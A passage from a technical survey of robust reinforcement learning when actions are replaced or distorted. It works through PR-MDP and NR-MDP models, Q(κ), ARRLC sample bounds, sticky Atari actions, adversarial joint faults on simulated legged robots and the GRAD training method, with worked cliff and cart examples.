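$$1 - \eta + \gamma\eta = 1 - \eta(1-\gamma).$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\eta = 1$, the contraction factor is 0.99, and about 230 rounds are enough to cut the error to a tenth. With $\eta = 0.1$, the contraction factor is 0.999, and the same reduction can take about 2,300 rounds, each of which includes solving a whole MDP. These counts are upper limits, and easy problems finish much sooner.

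The cliff example takes only a few rounds. Suppose alpha is 0.1 and the first adversary is harmless because it always steps forward. The walker's best response is the short path, worth 10. The adversary then learns to step off the edge. With $\eta = 1$, the walker switches to the detour and the value settles at 6. With $\eta = 0.1$, the adversary steps off only a tenth of the times it has control, so the risk is 1 percent per step. The short path is still worth 6.73, so the walker stays on it. After another update, the risk is 1.9 percent, the short path is worth 3.85, and the walker takes the detour.

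The values in the soft run are 10, 6.73 and 6. Tessler and colleagues prove that, in general, the value never rises from one round to the next and never drops below the true worst-case value. Someone who stops early will therefore tend to overestimate how robust the agent is. In the second round of the soft run, for example, the walker's policy appears to be worth 6.73, but it is worth −19.8 against a full-strength adversary.

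Small updates converge more slowly, but they may be less sensitive to errors in the estimated values, as they are in a similar single-agent method. Tessler and colleagues think this is reasonable to assume but do not prove it. They also warn that a small change in the adversary can dramatically change the agent's policy, as when the walker switches from the path to the detour.

### Learning from experience with Q(κ)

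Policy iteration needs to know how the environment works. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, doesn't. It keeps a table of action values and corrects one entry after each step, using the reward and the best value available in the next state. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, change one part of the correction. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, their Q(κ) algorithm applies

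$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \lambda\Big[r + \gamma\big((1-\kappa)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \kappa \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\big) - Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $\kappa$ plays the role of alpha. With $\kappa = 0$ this is ordinary Q-learning. The adversary exists only inside the formula, and one table serves both players because the adversary's best action is simply the one with the lowest entry.

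The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* therefore credits the method with learning robust policies without ever executing critical adversarial actions. Q(κ) does remove the need to stage attacks, but the agent may take the same actions while exploring, so the method doesn't make learning on real hardware safe. The minimum in the formula is only as accurate as the estimate for the worst action, and the convergence proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state. In the experiments, the agents explored at random 10 percent of the time, so they could still step off the cliff during training.

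For any fixed $\kappa$, the table converges to the robust values, which solve the same equations as the PR-MDP. The proof uses the fact that taking a maximum or a minimum can't widen the gap between two tables, so a weighted average of the maximum and minimum can't either. Discounting then shrinks the gap. If $\kappa$ falls to zero during training, the table converges to the ordinary optimal values.

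Klima and colleagues tested the method on a grid version of the cliff problem, where each move gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. They set $\kappa$ to 0.1 and trained with undisturbed actions, with 10 percent of actions replaced by random ones, and with 10 percent replaced by worst-case ones. They also tested Expected SARSA(κ), which replaces the maximum in the formula with an average over the agent's own policy, including its exploratory moves. The two κ methods did better than the standard algorithms over the first 100 episodes, especially under attack. After 100,000 episodes they still did better than Q-learning, but ordinary Expected SARSA did about as well as they did in some conditions. The small grid has few safe routes, which limits how much a better algorithm can improve the results.

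A second task, Puddle World, gave clearer results. Two agents jointly steer one robot around puddles, with one controlling vertical movement and the other horizontal. After training without attacks, Q(κ) did best at every attack probability from 0.001 to 0.2. Even at 0.001, it found a route as short as Q-learning's but farther from the puddles. In these tests, $\kappa$ matched the true attack probability. When Klima and colleagues fixed $\kappa$ at 0.1 and varied the true probability around it, the κ methods still did best in most cases. This suggests that a rough guess at the attack probability can be good enough, at least in small grids, although the three-step cliff shows that it isn't enough when two routes are close in value.

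### How many episodes learning takes

Klima and colleagues prove that Q(κ) converges but don't show how fast. In *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a bound for an algorithm called ARRLC. They assume $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps, rewards between 0 and 1, a known alpha (they write it as $\rho$) and a clean simulator for training. The learner doesn't know the rewards or transition probabilities.

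ARRLC keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every action's value. In each episode it works as follows:

1. The agent's policy picks the action with the highest optimistic value, and the adversary's policy picks the one with the lowest pessimistic value.
2. At each step, the simulator executes the adversary's action with probability alpha and the agent's otherwise.
3. The algorithm updates its estimates of the rewards and transitions from what happened.
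4. It then works backwards from the last step to the first, recomputing both sets of values with the PR-MDP equations. It adds a margin to the optimistic values and subtracts it from the pessimistic ones. The margin generally shrinks as an action's count of trials grows.

With high probability, the true worst-case value of the agent's policy lies between the two estimates for the starting state. The gap between them therefore bounds how far the policy can be from optimal, and ARRLC returns the policy with the smallest gap. Unlike Q(κ), ARRLC deliberately executes harmful actions, so it needs a simulator.

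Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes that suffices to get within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case return is

$$K \approx \frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\epsilon}.$$

The total regret, the shortfall in worst-case return summed over $K$ episodes, is at most of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K} + S^2AH^3$. Doubling the episode length multiplies the number of episodes needed by eight. When $\epsilon$ is well below $1/S$, the first term of the episode count dominates, and halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the count. For 48 states, 4 actions and 100 steps, an error of 1 point out of 100 gives about 9.4 billion episodes, nearly all of them from the second term. The bound describes how the difficulty grows, and real problems of that size usually need far fewer episodes.

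The first term matches the known lower bound on the number of episodes for ordinary reinforcement learning, without an adversary. When the permitted error is small enough for this term to dominate, planning for worst-case replacement therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed in the hardest cases by at most constant and logarithmic factors. But the lower bound comes from the case where alpha is 0, so it doesn't imply that learning is equally hard for every alpha. When alpha is 1, for example, there is nothing to learn because the agent has no control and every policy is equally good.

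Much of ARRLC's efficiency comes from the separation between the two players. Liu and colleagues compare it with two algorithms for general two-player games, whose bounds are larger by a factor of $A$ in one case and $H^2$ in the other. Their model-free version of ARRLC, which stores values but no estimated transitions, also has a bound larger by a factor of $H^2$.

The experiments with ARRLC used a cliff grid and an inverted pendulum. The agent trained with alpha at 0.2 in a clean environment and then had its actions disturbed in testing. Overall, ARRLC earned much more than a similar non-robust algorithm and learned faster than the method of Klima and colleagues. The test disturbances were random or fixed, such as always stepping down towards the cliff. The results show useful robustness but don't really test the guarantee, because these disturbances were not the worst case that the theory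 covers.

There seems to be no sharper bound for the PR-MDP itself as of late 2026, and there is little room for one when errors are very small. Related theory has concentrated on disturbed transitions. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) gave a Q-learning algorithm for R-contamination that converges as fast as ordinary Q-learning, within a constant factor. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an adversary whose changes are limited in total variation distance. This adversary moves a fixed amount of probability from the next states with the highest values to the worst state.

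R-contamination and total variation budgets are closer for actions than for transitions. If the agent's policy is deterministic, moving probability alpha away from its chosen action gives exactly the PR-MDP. The budgets differ more for transitions because the next state is often random even when the action isn't. R-contamination then takes probability from every outcome in proportion to its likelihood, whereas a total variation adversary removes the best outcomes first.

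### Random instead of worst-case replacement

If a fault picks the replacement at random, the minimum in the PR-MDP equations becomes an average. Suppose the walker on the cliff has four moves, one of which goes over the edge while the other three are harmless. At alpha 0.1, the risk of falling is 2.5 percent per step instead of 10 percent, and the short path is worth about 2 instead of −19.8. The detour is still better, but the alpha at which the walker should switch to it rises from 0.012 to 0.049.

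Shani and colleagues studied random replacement because learning agents randomly replace their own actions when they explore. They showed that the loss from replacement, compared with an undisturbed optimal policy, is at most $\alpha L/(1-\gamma)$, where $L$ is the most the agent can lose by following the replacement policy for one step and acting optimally afterwards. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1$, the loss is at most 5. When the agent is beside a cliff, $L$ is large, so the bound is not very informative.

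Their work also helps explain why Expected SARSA did well in the grid tests of Klima and colleagues. Expected SARSA learns values that account for its own random exploration, so it keeps away from the edge even without any information about an adversary.

The most familiar form of replacement in reinforcement learning repeats the agent's previous action, rather than substituting a worst-case or uniformly random one. The Arcade Learning Environment is software for testing agents on Atari 2600 games. Nearly all of these games are deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. To prevent this, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced sticky actions. At every step, with probability $\varsigma$, the environment repeats the previous action instead of executing the new one. If the agent keeps requesting the same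 new action, the chance that it takes effect after exactly $k$ repeats is $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$. (The paper prints this formula with the two probabilities swapped.) At the recommended value of $\varsigma = 0.25$, three quarters of new actions take effect at once, and the average delay is a third of a step.

The paper compared an algorithm called the Brute, which memorises successful sequences, with DQN, a neural network that reacts to the screen. The scores below are averages for agents trained and scored with sticky actions either off or at 0.25:

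| Game | Brute, off | Brute, sticky | DQN, off | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN lost at most 11 percent. A third algorithm, a version of SARSA, lost between 1 and 19 percent. The agents also trained with sticky actions, so the table shows that DQN can learn under this disturbance, but not that it would withstand one absent from training. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, turns sticky actions on by default. In its tests, sticky actions usually lowered scores, but Rainbow, a successor to DQN, still outperformed DQN.

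The harm done by a given replacement probability depends on how the replacement action is chosen. DQN's small losses with sticky actions therefore don't mean that agents can easily cope with losing control a quarter of the time. The designers chose sticky actions partly to avoid making existing games harder. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and can fall off, an agent can prepare for a sticky action by pausing before it reaches the edge. It can't prepare this way for uniformly random replacement, and a worst-case adversary with alpha at 0.25 would push a player who stayed at the edge off the pyramid after four steps on average.

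### Faults that last

In the PR-MDP, the adversary takes control at random, independently at each step, so with alpha at 0.1 it keeps control for an average of only 1.1 steps at a time. A jammed joint, by contrast, stays jammed until someone repairs it. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) locked one joint of a robot for a set number of steps, freed it, and then let the policy finish the task. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy succeeded. A long fault can leave the robot in a position from which the policy can't recover, even after the joint works again.

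Independent draws can also make a task look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that faults still affect 10 percent of steps in the long run but last ten steps on average, and that any fault beside the cliff causes a fall. The chance of a fault on the three-step path drops from 27 to 12 percent because the faulty steps are clustered, and the value of the short path rises from −19.8 to −3.2. If the walker also knows that its last step went as intended, the risk is only 3.3 percent and the short path has a value of 6.4, which is higher than the detour's. In a task where the agent can recover from one bad step but not from ten in a row, clustering would instead increase the risk.

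The walker needs some record of recent faults to use this knowledge. The optimal PR-MDP policy ignores such a record because, when faults are drawn independently, the last one doesn't help predict the next. Klima and colleagues mention adding a marker to the state that shows who is in control. This would double the number of states, and the agent often can't observe a fault directly. *CAPABLE* (2026) treats a lasting fault as a hidden change in a robot's dynamics, and its policy has to infer the effects from what happened after earlier commands.

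*Cutting Your Losses* (2019) keeps the worst-case view but lets the adversary strike only once. The adversary chooses when some actuators fail, and from then on the agent can use only the rest. The agent therefore learns one policy for before the failure, which avoids states where losing an actuator would do the most damage, and another for after it.

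## Smooth distortion by shifting or scaling the action

A worn or badly calibrated motor usually still follows its commands, but inaccurately. Three models describe such errors: one blends the agent's action with an adversary's, one adds a shift to the action, and one multiplies it by a scaling factor. All three limit the size of the error but not how fast it changes, although experimenters often hold the error fixed for a whole episode.

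### Three ways to bound the error

In the NR-MDP, the agent picks an action $b$, the adversary picks $\bar b$, and the environment receives

$$a' = (1-\alpha)\,b + \alpha\,\bar b.$$

As in the PR-MDP, Tessler and colleagues judge the agent's policy by its return against the most damaging adversary. The set of actions must be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, because otherwise the blend might not be an action. Torques between −1 and 1 form a convex set, but the buttons of a game controller don't, because nine tenths of "left" plus one tenth of "right" is not a button. The PR-MDP never averages actions, so it works for both kinds of action set.

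A small shift can have an abrupt effect even when the set of commands is convex. In the lunar lander of Tan and colleagues, any main-engine command from −1 to 0 switches the engine off, and any command above 0 fires it at between 50 and 100 percent of its power. A shift from 0 to 0.01 therefore starts the engine at half power. An agent can keep the engine off by commanding −1, since even a shift of 1, the attacker's whole budget, only raises the command to 0. The side engines are harder to keep off because every command that does so, from −0.5 to 0.5, is at most 0.5 away from firing one.

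The additive model is

$$a' = a + \delta, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \beta,$$

where the norm measures the total size of the shift across all motors. Lee and colleagues interpret the budget $\beta$ as the energy an attacker needs to influence an actuator, or as how conspicuous the attack may be. The choice of norm matters when there are many motors. If $\beta = 0.3$ limits the largest single error, all eight joints of a four-legged robot can be off by 0.3 at once. If it limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$, eight equal errors can be at most 0.106 each.

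The multiplicative model scales each motor's command separately:

$$a'_i = (1+\delta_i)\,a_i, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) used this perturbation to represent physical failures and errors in the actuator model. They held $\delta$ fixed over time because such faults barely change while the robot walks.

The three models differ most when the intended action is zero or at its limit. With actions in $[-1, 1]$ and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ all set to 0.1, the executed action can take these values:

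| Model | Typical fault | Intended action 0 | Intended action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend (NR-MDP) | An interfering force that also weakens the agent's control | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Additive | A biased actuator or a steady load | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Multiplicative | A weak motor or a miscalibrated amplifier | 0 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

A motor with a limit of 1 would cut an action of 1.1 back to 1. Blending never exceeds the limit, because it shrinks the agent's action to at most 0.9 before adding a shift of at most 0.1. However, this makes the error at the limit larger, and an agent that requests full torque may get only 0.8.

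The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* compares the NR-MDP to an unexpected weight on a robot arm, but this analogy has another flaw. Even if $\bar b$ is constant, the blend multiplies the agent's command by $1-\alpha$, which a weight on a stationary arm doesn't do. An additive shift describes that case better.

Feedback copes with scaling more easily than with a shift. In the earlier cart example, the controller commanded $-kx$ at distance $x$ from the mark, and a constant motor error $d$ left the cart $d/k$ away from it. If the motor instead scales the command by $1+\delta$, the position obeys

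$$x' = \big[1 - k(1+\delta)\big]\,x,$$

and the cart still settles exactly on the mark as long as $k(1+\delta)$ is between 0 and 2. With $k = 0.5$, a weak motor only makes it slower to arrive. A motor that is too strong can do more harm. With $k = 1.5$ and a motor 40 percent too strong, the factor in brackets is −1.1, and the cart overshoots further at every step.

### Why a random choice can be safer

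Tessler and colleagues use a one-step example to show that the best NR-MDP policy may have to be random. Actions lie in $[-1, 1]$, the reward is the square of the executed action, and we set alpha to 0.1.

If the agent always picks 1, the adversary picks −1, the executed action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. Always picking −1 gives the same result, and anything in between is worse. Now suppose that the agent flips a fair coin between 1 and −1, and the adversary knows the odds but can't see the result. If the adversary picks $\bar b$, the expected reward is

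$$\tfrac12(0.9 + 0.1\,\bar b)^2 + \tfrac12(-0.9 + 0.1\,\bar b)^2 = 0.81 + 0.01\,\bar b^2.$$

The adversary's best choice is $\bar b = 0$, which leaves the agent with 0.81. A push that hurts one of the agent's two actions helps the other, so if the adversary pushes at full strength, the agent gets 0.64 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.82. No policy can guarantee more than 0.81, because if the adversary always picks 0, the executed action never exceeds 0.9 in size.

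The coin helps only if the adversary can't see how it lands. In the additive attacks of Lee and colleagues and of Tan and colleagues, the attacker computes the shift after the agent has drawn its action. Tan and colleagues accordingly train the agent to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, R(s_t, a_t + \delta)\Big],$$

with the minimum inside the expectation. If the blending adversary could also see the draw, it would always push the other way, and the coin-flipper would be back at 0.64. Someone who intercepts commands on a network can see the draw. A worn gearbox can't react to it, so assuming that every disturbance responds to the drawn action would be too pessimistic.

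Randomising helps here because the reward is high at both ends of the range and low in the middle. Steering around a post is similar, since the agent can pass on either side but can't go straight ahead. If the reward were $1 - a'^2$ instead, the agent should aim for 0, which guarantees a reward of 0.99. In general, when the value is a concave function of the executed action, the agent can replace a random choice of action with the average action and do at least as well against every $\bar b$.

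Under replacement, the agent doesn't need the coin even with the squared reward. It picks 1, the adversary substitutes 0 a tenth of the time, and the expected reward is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9.$$

This is the best guarantee available, because the adversary can always reduce the reward from its own tenth to zero. The agent does better here than under blending, but the order reverses with the reward $1 - a'^2$, where the agent gets 0.9 under replacement and 0.99 under blending. The same alpha can therefore be a mild disturbance in one model and a severe one in the other, depending on the task.

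### Why the order of play matters

Suppose that neither player may randomise. If the agent commits first in the squared-reward example, it gets 0.64. If the adversary commits first, the agent can match the sign of $\bar b$ and get $(0.9 + 0.1|\bar b|)^2$, so the adversary picks 0 and the agent gets 0.81. For a general alpha up to one half,

$$\max_b \min_{\bar b}\,(a')^2 = (1-2\alpha)^2 \;<\; \min_{\bar b} \max_b\,(a')^2 = (1-\alpha)^2$$

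whenever alpha is above 0. When alpha is larger than one half, the left side is 0, because the adversary can cancel anything the agent does. The maximum and minimum are therefore not interchangeable over deterministic policies. Once both players may randomise, both orders give 0.81.

This complicates policy iteration. The plain minimum that improves the adversary's policy in the PR-MDP isn't enough here, because the value no longer splits into one term for each player. The adversary's improvement step has to solve a small game in every state:

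$$\min_{\bar\pi}\, \max_b\; \mathbb{E}_{\bar b \sim \bar\pi}\big[\,Q\big(s,\,(1-\alpha)b + \alpha \bar b\big)\big].$$

With the squared reward, the players cycle forever if we let each one reply to the other's last move instead of solving the game. The agent picks 1 and the adversary replies with −1. The agent's best reply to −1 is −1, which earns the full reward of 1. The adversary then switches to 1 and the agent follows, so the reward keeps alternating between 0.64 and 1 instead of settling at 0.81. Under replacement, the same procedure stops at once, with the agent at 1 and the adversary at 0.

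If the game is solved exactly in each state, the largest error in the value function shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ per round, as in the PR-MDP. But solving it exactly takes a lot of computation. For a robot with eight joints, dividing each torque into just ten levels gives each player 100 million possible actions in every state.

With neural networks, Tessler and colleagues reuse their PR-MDP method for the NR-MDP, where they call it a heuristic. Both players are deterministic networks, so the search may exclude the best policy. In their tuning experiments on a one-legged hopping robot, the PR-MDP version worked best with alpha between 0.1 and 0.15. The NR-MDP version was often competitive but showed no clear pattern, and slight changes in the settings could change the result radically. The lack of a deterministic equilibrium may partly explain this, but the experiment didn't test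 that explanation.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) responded by searching for a random equilibrium. They treat each player's strategy as a distribution over network weights and sample from it by adding noise to every gradient step. Noise can help in a toy game where the agent picks $\theta$ to raise $\theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega$ and the adversary picks $\omega$ to lower it, both between −2 and 2. At $\theta = 1$ and $\omega = 0.5$, both gradients are zero, so ordinary gradient training stops with a payoff of −0.25, although the agent could get 2 by jumping to $\theta = -2$. Noise lets the training move off such points.

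On eight simulated control tasks with alpha at 0.1, the noisy method generally coped better with changed masses and friction than the gradient method of Tessler and colleagues. It also did well at balancing an inverted pendulum, where Tessler and colleagues had reported a failure. The comparison is weaker because Kamalaruban and colleagues tried 24 exploration settings per task for their own method and six for the baseline, and because the trained agent is a single deterministic network, which lacks the protection of choosing actions at random. They present the method as a more stable way to train and don't claim that random equilibria are a better goal.

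### Searching for the worst scaling

With a fixed multiplicative fault, the adversary only has to choose one number per joint. Otomo and colleagues searched for the worst choice without access to the policy network, using nothing but the total reward from simulated walks. Their best method was differential evolution, which works as follows:

1. Start with a population of random fault vectors, each component between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
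2. For each vector, build a rival by taking the most damaging vector so far and adding a multiple of the difference between two others. Mix some components of the rival with the original, and clip the result to the allowed range.
3. Run 100 walks with the rival and keep it if the average reward is no higher than the original's.
4. Repeat for many generations.

They attacked the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Humanoid, both simulated robots trained with PPO. On Ant, differential evolution found stronger attacks than random search or numerical gradient descent given the same computing time. Ant's reward dropped substantially once $\epsilon$ reached 0.3. The most damaging faults concentrated on the leg that does most of the work and made its motors too strong, so the leg pushed up too hard and the robot tended to fall.

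Humanoid's reward hardly changed, even at $\epsilon = 0.5$. Otomo and colleagues suggest that it had learned to avoid falls because it fell so often in training, or that joint errors affect its walk less because fewer feet touch the ground. The search may also have missed the damaging faults, since Humanoid has 17 joints to search over and Ant has eight, so the result doesn't establish that Humanoid is safe.

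### Policies trained on fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, without acting in the environment. This avoids risky trial and error, but the agent never sees how a faulty motor responds to its own commands. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training this way makes the policies more fragile.

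They trained three offline algorithms (BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL) on data from a well-trained policy. BCQ and TD3+BC keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour, and IQL avoids relying on value estimates for actions outside the data. For comparison, they trained PPO, SAC and TD3 online, by interaction with the simulator. The robots were Ant, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. Each joint's scaling factor stayed fixed through an episode. It could deviate from 1 by up to 0.3 on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and by up to 0.5 on Ant. In the random condition, the experimenters drew the factors uniformly from this range. In the adversarial condition, they ran differential evolution for 30 generations. The returns below are averages over the three algorithms in each group, with 1,000 episodes per algorithm and condition:

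| Robot | Training | No fault | Random fault | Adversarial fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

Under random faults, the offline policies lost 28 to 36 percent of their return, and the online ones lost 17 to 33 percent. Adversarial faults did far more damage. On HalfCheetah, the offline policies lost 94 percent and the online ones 42 percent. On Ant, the offline policies ended up with a negative return, while the online ones lost 75 percent. On Hopper, both groups lost about 85 percent. Results also varied within groups, with PPO losing only 12 percent on HalfCheetah, much less than the other two online algorithms.

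Returns under random faults varied widely. BCQ's return on Hopper averaged 1,556, with a standard deviation of 1,296. Because the factors last for the whole episode, the robot can walk almost normally or fall early, depending on the draw. A test with only a few random faults could easily miss the bad cases. Fault size also matters a great deal. When Ayabe and colleagues lowered its limit on Ant from 0.5 to 0.3, the offline policies' adversarial return rose from −1,280 to 1,689.

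I doubt Ayabe and colleagues' conclusion that the offline setting itself is the main cause of the fragility, because their other results suggest that the contents of the dataset matter at least as much as the lack of interaction. When they trained the same offline algorithms on data from a less skilled policy, the adversarial return rose to 649 on Hopper, 3,281 on HalfCheetah and 1,711 on Ant. The resulting policies lost 41 percent of their normal return on HalfCheetah, about the same as the online policies, and on Ant they lost less than the online policies did.

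The paper's explanation is that less skilled data cover a wider range of states and actions. Speed could also matter, at least on HalfCheetah. The policies trained on expert data earned twice the normal return of those trained on weaker data, mostly by running faster, and a faster gait may leave less margin for a motor error. The experiment changed coverage and skill together, so it can't separate the two explanations.

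Ayabe and colleagues tried the simple remedy of putting the faults into the dataset. They multiplied the recorded actions by random or adversarial factors and left the recorded rewards and next states unchanged. Random factors had little effect. Adversarial factors sharply reduced the policies' return even when the motors worked, from 2,533 to 454 on Hopper and from 10,814 to 857 on HalfCheetah.

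A little algebra suggests why. If the expert's action was $a$, a policy trained on the altered dataset learns to output $(1+\delta)a$. With working motors, it then moves as the expert would with faulty ones. With faulty motors, the environment scales the action again, to $(1+\delta)^2 a$. To compensate for the fault, the policy would have to output $a/(1+\delta)$, and it could learn this only from data that show what a faulty motor does with each command. Ayabe and colleagues therefore recommend online fine-tuning, in which the policy is trained while the faults are present.

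## Distortions that change slowly over time

The harm caused by an action error can depend on how long the error stays in the same direction, as well as on its size. Suppose a motor error shifts a cart at every step and nothing corrects it. If the error is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, independently at each step, most of the shifts cancel, and after 100 steps the cart is typically about $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$ from where it should be. If the error is always +0.1, the cart is off by 10 after the same number of steps. A limit on error size alone does not distinguish between these two cases.

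### Which errors feedback can cancel

The comparison changes once a controller watches the cart. As in the earlier example, it commands $-kx$ at distance $x$ from the mark and, if it has a memory, can also subtract the last motor error. The cart's typical (root-mean-square) distance from the mark is then:

| Controller | Independent errors of ±0.1 | Constant error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, after 100 steps | 1 | 10 |
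| Feedback with $k = 0.5$ | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Feedback with $k = 1$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Feedback with $k = 1$, minus the last error | 0.14 | 0 |

Without correction, the constant error does ten times as much damage as the independent errors. If the controller stores the last error and subtracts it, the constant error does no damage, but the independent errors do slightly more, because the subtraction adds a second random term.

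Control engineers usually get the same effect with integral action, which adds up the tracking error over time and feeds the total into the command. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a robot driving up a slope. A controller that pushes only in proportion to the speed error gives no push when the error is zero, so the robot climbs too slowly. An integral term keeps growing until the push balances gravity and the error disappears. Integral action cancels any constant disturbance exactly if the loop is stable and the motor is strong enough. Cancelling an oscillating disturbance exactly requires a controller that contains an oscillator of the same frequency. Integral action can also make the machine overshoot after the motor reaches its limit, because the total keeps growing while a larger command has no effect.

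Most reinforcement-learning policies are networks without memory, so they have no such running total. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, added one. They doubled the outputs of the policy network, sent half of them straight to the machine and the other half to an integrator, and added the integrator's total to the command. The agent learned to use both halves without a model of the machine. In tests on a power-grid inverter and a motor drive, this reduced the lasting error by up to 52 percent compared with the same algorithm without the integrator, so about half of the error remained even in the best case.

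Legged robots have a harder time with lasting forces than with brief pushes. *SAC-Loco* (2025), a study of four-legged walking, notes that an earlier training scheme taught robots to react less aggressively to brief pushes but was ineffective against large persistent forces. A robot has to lean into a steady force for as long as it lasts, and its motors may not be strong enough.

### A limit on the rate of change

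Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, turn the idea of a slowly changing error into a constraint on the adversary. If $p_t$ is the shift that the adversary adds to the action at step $t$, then

$$\lVert p_t \rVert \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert \le \bar\epsilon.$$

The first limit is the usual one on size, and the second is on the change from one step to the next. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.02$, an adversary that wants to go from +0.1 to −0.1 needs ten steps. The second limit has no effect once $\bar\epsilon$ reaches $2\epsilon$, because two shifts of size at most $\epsilon$ can never differ by more than that:

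$$\lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert \le \lVert p_{t+1} \rVert + \lVert p_t \rVert \le 2\epsilon.$$

In the cart example, the controller that subtracts the last error ends each step exactly $|p_{t+1} - p_t|$ from the mark, which is at most 0.02 under these limits. Without the rate limit, an adversary could flip the sign of the error at every step and keep the cart 0.2 away, twice as far as it could with a memoryless controller that uses $k = 1$. The controller with memory is therefore the better choice if $\bar\epsilon$ is below 0.1 and the worse one if it is above.

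Even these distortions can change quickly. Liang and colleagues mostly set $\bar\epsilon$ to a fifth of $\epsilon$, so a full reversal takes ten steps regardless of the size limit. For the simulated Humanoid robot, whose steps last 0.015 seconds, that is 0.15 seconds. This speed is plausible for a gust or a stumble, but far too fast for gearbox wear.

The definition also leaves out one very persistent fault, a motor that always delivers 90 percent of its command. The shift is −0.1 when the agent commands 1 and +0.1 when it commands −1, so an agent that switches between the two makes the shift jump by 0.2 in one step, although the motor has not changed. A model of worn motors should limit how fast the scaling factor changes and let the shift vary with the command.

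### Training against a growing population

The agent can't see the current shift directly, although its best action may depend on it. Liang and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a two-player game with hidden information, and give both players networks with a memory (an LSTM). Their training method, GRAD, adapts an existing game-solving algorithm called Policy Space Response Oracles. It keeps a population of agents and a population of adversaries, and works as follows:

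1. Play every agent against every adversary and record the average returns in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each player picks one member of its population, and compute the equilibrium. This gives a mixture, such as "agent A 60 percent of the time, agent B 40 percent".
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against adversaries drawn from their mixture, and add it to the population.
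4. Train a new adversary in the same way against the mixture of agents, within both limits on the shift, and add it too.
5. Fill in the missing entries of the table, recompute the mixtures and repeat until neither player gains from a new policy.

The one-step game with the squared reward shows why the mixtures help. The executed action was $0.9b + 0.1\bar b$, and players who replied only to each other's last move kept cycling. Suppose that GRAD starts with one agent that picks 1 and one adversary that picks −1. The agent's best reply is −1, which joins the agent population. The adversary population then adds 1. With these two policies on each side, the equilibrium is for both players to choose 1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives an expected reward of 0.82. Against this agent, the adversary does better by picking 0, which lowers the expected reward to 0.81. No new policy helps either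 player after that, so the loop stops at the best return the agent can guarantee.

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length, the number of actions is finite and each newly trained policy is close to a true best response. The proof relies on the number of deterministic policies being finite, and in the worst case the training loop has to add all of them. The proof does not cover robots that choose continuous torques, so the support for using GRAD on them comes only from experiments.

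### How well GRAD works

The experiments used the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid from the MuJoCo physics engine. For the action tests, Liang and colleagues compared GRAD with agents trained on the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP, and with WocaR-PPO, a defence designed mainly for disturbed observations. They trained new adversaries from scratch against each finished agent, once with the rate limit and once without. This is a tougher test than reusing the training adversary, which the agent has already learned to handle. They trained each agent with ten random seeds and reported the one with the median robust performance instead of the best.

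On Humanoid, GRAD's return was 40 percent above the baselines under rate-limited action attacks, the kind it trained against. It was also 17 percent above them under standard action attacks, which is more surprising because the standard adversary can use perturbations that were absent from GRAD's training.

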